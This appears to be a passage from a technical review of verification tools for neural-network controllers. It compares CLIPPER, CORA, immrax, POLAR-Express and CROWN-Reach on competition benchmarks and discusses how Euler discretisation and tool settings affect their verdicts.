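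CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved in 2026 that the original single pendulum system satisfies its specification. The immrax team simulated the continuous version from the top corner of the initial set and found a violation, because the pendulum was not within 1 rad of upright after half a second. These results can both be right because the systems are different.

The controller probably does worse when it reacts faster because the network pushes less as the pendulum approaches the permitted range. A held command is slightly out of date, so it is stronger than the one the network would give now. By a rough estimate, if the push faded steadily to zero over the half-second, commands that were 0.025 s old on average would move the pendulum about 0.02 rad further. The margin is small enough for this to matter, since the 2024 change of 0.025 rad in the starting range reversed the verdict.

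A digital controller in a real device works at fixed intervals, so the sample-and-hold verdict is the relevant one. immrax's short running times are also hard to compare with those of the other tools, because it doesn't have to combine a new network analysis with a new hold at every control step.

### Did immrax verify attitude control?

The 2026 results table marks immrax's attitude control run with a cross, which contradicts the accompanying text. The 2025 report has the same contradiction, and its abstract lists attitude control and the single pendulum as benchmarks where immrax's time model led to a different result.

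The text, which says that immrax verified the attitude control benchmark, is more likely to be right. A falsification requires a violating trajectory, and the immrax team describes one for the single pendulum but not for attitude control, where it only names the method it used to compute the reachable set.

The benchmark's wording may explain the cross. The definition first requires that the system not reach an unsafe box and then adds, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Someone who read "specification" as "the system reaches the unsafe box" would mark a successful safety proof with a cross. The organisers could then have taken the supposed disparity from the table. This is a guess, but rerunning the public code would settle it.

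### POLAR-Express and a longer docking problem

In 2023 Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with five existing tools and with their baseline of α,β-CROWN and Flow*. They chose every tool's settings, so the results show how the tools performed when people other than their developers ran them. The results are three years old, and several of the tools have improved since.

Their hardest problem was a quadrotor called QUAD20, with twelve state variables and a controller of the same size as the competition's (three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons). POLAR-Express verified it in 529 s with 12 threads and in 1,007 s with one. No other tool produced a usable result:

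| Tool | Result on QUAD20 |
|---|---|
| JuliaReach | set became far too large after 25 control steps |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | failed after 3 control steps |
| NNV | failed after 1 control step |
| Verisig 2.0 | failed during the first control step, after 5 hours |
| RINO | stopped by a division by zero |
| CORA | computed sets did not contain the simulated trajectories |

Wang and colleagues refer readers to the paper on POLAR, the tool's forerunner, for the initial set and target. QUAD20 may therefore differ from the competition's quadrotor problem, although the plant and controller have the same dimensions.

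CORA's result is more worrying than an "unknown" would be, because a proof is invalid if the computed set it relies on leaves out states that the system can reach. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with CORA on a smaller benchmark, where even its ordinary simulations differed from those of the other tools. Simulations involve no over-approximation, so the difference suggests that CORA may have been given a slightly different model, in which case the fault could lie in the test rather than in CORA. The best reason to trust CORA's verdict on the competition's quadrotor is that POLAR and CROWN-Reach agree with it.

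The docking problem in the same test is useful because it changes several of the conditions that might explain the failures in the competition:

| | Competition | POLAR-Express test |
|---|---|---|
| Position coordinates | 70 to 106 each | 24 to 26 each |
| Velocities | −0.28 to 0.28 each | exactly −0.1378 each |
| Smallest slack at the start | 0.007 | 0.075 |
| Control steps | 40 | 120 |
| Hidden layers | 2 × 256 tanh | 2 × 64 tanh |
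| Proofs for the full initial set | none | POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach |

POLAR-Express took 46 s, JuliaReach 37 s and CORA 34 s. The speed limit has the same nonlinear formula as in the competition, and the horizon has three times as many control steps, so neither the formula nor the number of steps can by itself make docking impossible to verify. This problem is easier than the competition's in every other row of the table, so these results don't show whether the competition's main obstacle is its wider initial set, smaller slack or larger network.

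Wang and colleagues also model the speed limit as a fifth state variable with its own differential equation. This lets a tool follow the limit together with the position instead of evaluating a nonlinear formula at the end. (Their printed equation divides by the speed limit where it should divide by the distance. This must be a misprint, since the limit would otherwise fall below the spacecraft's speed within two seconds.)

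The test also includes two problems that go beyond the competition's continuous benchmarks. In one, a car must climb a hill in 150 control steps. It has two state variables, one of which is initially uncertain, and POLAR-Express verified it in about 3 s. In the other, a network controls a quadrotor by choosing from a fixed list of commands, so the system can switch abruptly between them. POLAR-Express verified 30 control steps in 13 s, and Verisig 2.0 took 16 minutes.

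Who tunes a tool may also matter. JuliaReach returned "unknown" on a cruise control problem in this test, but it has verified the competition's version in under a second every year since 2021. The test used a different network (three layers of 20 tanh neurons), so the settings may not be the only reason for the different results.

### How CLIPPER works

CLIPPER brings the splitting methods of open-loop verifiers to systems with a plant. It works in discrete time, and its analysis has five stages.

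CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear term in the plant's equations between two surfaces. It lays a grid over the term's range and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. Flat pieces join the lower values into one surface and the upper values into the other.

**Simplifying the enclosure.** It then replaces each surface with a single linear function over the whole box. For the lower bound, the function has the form

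a · x + b, with b = the smallest value of L(p) − a · p over all grid points p

where L(p) is the stored lower value. This choice of b makes the bound valid for any slope a, so an optimiser can search for the slope that gives the tightest result.

The bounds on the plant now have the same form as CROWN's bounds on neurons. CLIPPER can therefore join the plant and the network into one graph, add a copy for every control step and pass linear bounds through all of it.

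To check the specification, CLIPPER first draws a box around the states after each control step, which is fast but loses correlations. If the boxes don't settle whether the specification holds, it calculates bounds that depend on the initial state and so keep some of the correlations across steps.

If the result is still too coarse, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and repeats the analysis on each part. It can split the range of a state variable, at the start or at a later control step, or separate the cases where a neuron's input is positive from those where it is negative. It estimates which split would improve the bound most by calculating how sensitive the bound is to each part of the graph.

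To see why splitting helps, suppose the plant contains x², with x between −1 and 1 and grid points at −1, 0 and 1. The upper surface is then |x|. The best single linear bound above it is the constant 1, which is far too high near zero. After a split at zero, CLIPPER can use −x on the left half and x on the right, which match the upper surface exactly.

CLIPPER's main difference from tools that divide only the initial set is that it can also split at later control steps. Akinwande and colleagues measured the benefit by running CLIPPER with and without later splits, stopping both versions after 96 subproblems. When CLIPPER could split only the initial set, the final set's volume was 1.4 times as large on the unicycle and 1.7 times as large on attitude control. These problems have four and six dimensions, so the final sets were on average 8% to 9% wider in each dimension. Allowing later splits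 also took 15% to 25% longer, so the gain on these two problems is modest.

CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split on any competition benchmark it attempted. Its developers conclude that most of the error affecting the bound comes from the plant. On the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons had input ranges containing both positive and negative values during the first pass. This supports the earlier point that the worst-case difficulty of verifying a ReLU network matters little for these small controllers.

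### Results on twelve discretised instances

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the twelve 2025 benchmarks. They compared it with three competition tools and two older discrete-time tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. The two older tools turn the plant, the network and the horizon into a mixed-integer program, and accept only ReLU controllers. OVERTVerify comes from the OVERT project, which took part in the 2020 competition.

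Times in the table are in seconds. A cross here means the tool failed with an error or computed sets that were too large, and a dash means it doesn't support the instance. For specifications that don't hold, the time is for computing the reachable sets, because there is nothing to prove.

| Instance | Specification holds | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
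| Cruise control | yes | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA, ReLU | yes, as reported | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 | 984 |
| TORA, sigmoid | no | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA, ReLU with tanh output | no | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Unicycle | yes | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Single pendulum | no | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane | no | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | – | – |
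| Attitude control | yes | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | yes | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | yes | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation, standard | yes | 865 | 265 | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | yes | 106 | 7.4 | × | × | – | – |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved ten instances and CORA eight. These totals include the four specifications that don't hold, for which a tool only had to finish computing its sets. CLIPPER produced six proofs and CORA five, and attitude control accounts for the difference. immrax, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify produced three proofs each, and CROWN-Reach produced one.

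CLIPPER was the fastest tool on six of the ten instances it solved. It uses OvertPoly's method of enclosing the plant, but was 50 times as fast as OvertPoly on the unicycle and about 800 times as fast on TORA. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which fit a rotated set loosely (the wrapping effect), so it has to split more.

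CLIPPER and immrax also computed sets for the airplane's full initial set, and the competition has no comparable result. But the specification is false, so finishing the computation doesn't show that the sets were precise enough to prove anything useful about a plant with twelve state variables.

No tool certified the docking benchmark. The plant equations are linear, so CLIPPER has no nonlinear terms to enclose, and the remaining sources of error are the network, the box-shaped sets and the specification. This fits the earlier suggestion that the plant isn't the main obstacle.

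### How Euler integration changes the answers

In three instances, forward Euler integration makes a specification false that the competition's tools have proved for the original system.

The two TORA controllers with a goal region have a time step of 0.5 s. If the arm exerts no force, each Euler step multiplies the size of the cart's oscillation by 1.12, so ten steps roughly triple it. By a hand calculation, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set then ends at position 1.5 with velocity −2.2, while the nearest corner of the goal region is at position 0.2 with velocity −0.9. The arm's force can shift the cart's state by less than 0.9 over the ten steps, which is too little to reach the goal. The goal is also out of reach at every earlier step. No controller could satisfy the specification, so a violation gives no information about the networks.

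On the single pendulum, the error is much smaller but still large enough to make a safe trajectory violate the specification. Euler integration moves the pendulum with the velocity from the start of each step, so a pendulum that is speeding up towards upright lags behind the real one. Suppose the real pendulum starts at the top corner of the initial set, at 1.175 rad and moving away from upright at 0.2 rad/s, and a constant acceleration brings it to exactly 1 rad after half a second. The Euler version would still be at 1.0275 rad, outside the specification.

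The row for TORA's ReLU controller also seems to contain an error. Akinwande and colleagues state a time step of 1 s and list the specification as true, but no controller could satisfy it with Euler steps of that length, as the discussion of VenMAS's results showed.

Five tools nevertheless reported a proof for this instance. They are unlikely to share a bug, so the runs probably used a different time step from the one described. A step of 0.1 s, for example, would keep the oscillation nearly constant for 20 steps but cover only 2 s instead of 20 s. We don't know which system the tools analysed, so we should not count this row as a proof of the stated problem. Excluding it leaves CLIPPER with five proofs and CORA with four.

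Even where a specification remains true, a discrete-time proof covers only the states at the time steps. It doesn't rule out a brief violation between steps or account for the difference between Euler integration and the real motion.

### Why two competition tools did so much worse

Akinwande and colleagues list eight instances as true. In the 2026 competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified all of them except docking. In the discretised test, CORA verified five of them and CROWN-Reach one.

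CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its code. They replaced its continuous-time integration with the Euler formula, switched off its search for counterexamples and added settings for instances the developers had not configured. For the remaining instances, they kept the developers' competition settings, which were chosen for continuous-time integration.

They don't give a reason for each failure. The cruise control result suggests that the adapted program had a technical problem, because that specification has a wide margin and CROWN-Reach proves the original in 3 s. Removing the continuous integration should also have made the task easier, since the tool no longer has to enclose the motion between time steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about CROWN-Reach's usual method.

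CORA does support discrete time, so its failures are harder to explain. Akinwande and colleagues attribute its failures on attitude control and the airplane to the computation its sets require, which grows with state dimension and network size. But CORA verified attitude control in 5 s and the quadrotor in 33 s in the 2026 competition. It also verified an attitude control problem with the same network size in Wang and colleagues' test. Akinwande and colleagues would need to explain why the discretised versions are so much harder. A difference in settings or in CORA's discrete-time code seems at least as likely a cause.

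immrax, too, ran with a different method. In the competition, it used tilting polytopes for attitude control and the robust navigation task, but the outside test used its older box method. It still proved attitude control, but not the navigation task.

Akinwande and colleagues took some care to compare the tools fairly. They checked the other tools' settings against the competition scripts, and reran every CORA instance after finding that their own general settings had made CORA's sets larger. On the unicycle, they gave immrax the same split that CLIPPER used. On cruise control, they could not use CORA's intended precision because that setting made the program crash.

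But CLIPPER's developers were testing their own tool, and they chose the benchmarks, the time model and the way of counting successes. The test leaves out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and cart-pole. Two of these are among the suite's harder problems, and cart-pole is one of the two that remain unsolved. The comparison also omits JuliaReach, which verified the less robust double pendulum in the competition. The test ran on a desktop computer with 16 cores and a 12 GB graphics card, so its times can't be compared with those from the competition's server. Entering CLIPPER in a future edition would allow a direct comparison, but the tool would first need a way to handle continuous time.

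### A small plant with a camera

CLIPPER was also tested on a system with a much more complicated network but only two state variables, a car's speed and its distance to a stationary obstacle. The car must brake before it reaches the obstacle, and its controller works from camera images. The system's equations are linear.

A second network replaces the camera and generates an image from the distance and four additional numbers that represent variation in the scene. These numbers can change at every control step, so an analysis that joins three steps has 14 uncertain inputs, two from the state and four from each image. Each additional number stays within ±0.01, which makes them easier to handle than 14 state variables with wide starting ranges.

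Cai, Fan and Bak had studied this system in 2025. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells, looked for failures by simulation and tried to prove the remaining cells safe with α,β-CROWN. Joining more control steps into one network let them prove more cells safe but made the network larger, and they could join at most three. For a convolutional controller that runs 20 times a second, 3,868 cells, or 39% of the state space, remained undecided.

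Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to these undecided cells. In some of them, the car is so far from the obstacle that drag alone slows it enough, whatever the network outputs. A simple calculation proves those cells safe, so they don't test the verifier. The other cells require bounds on the combined image and control network at every step. The experiments took 120 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, although the plant has only two state variables, compared with twelve for the quadrotor.
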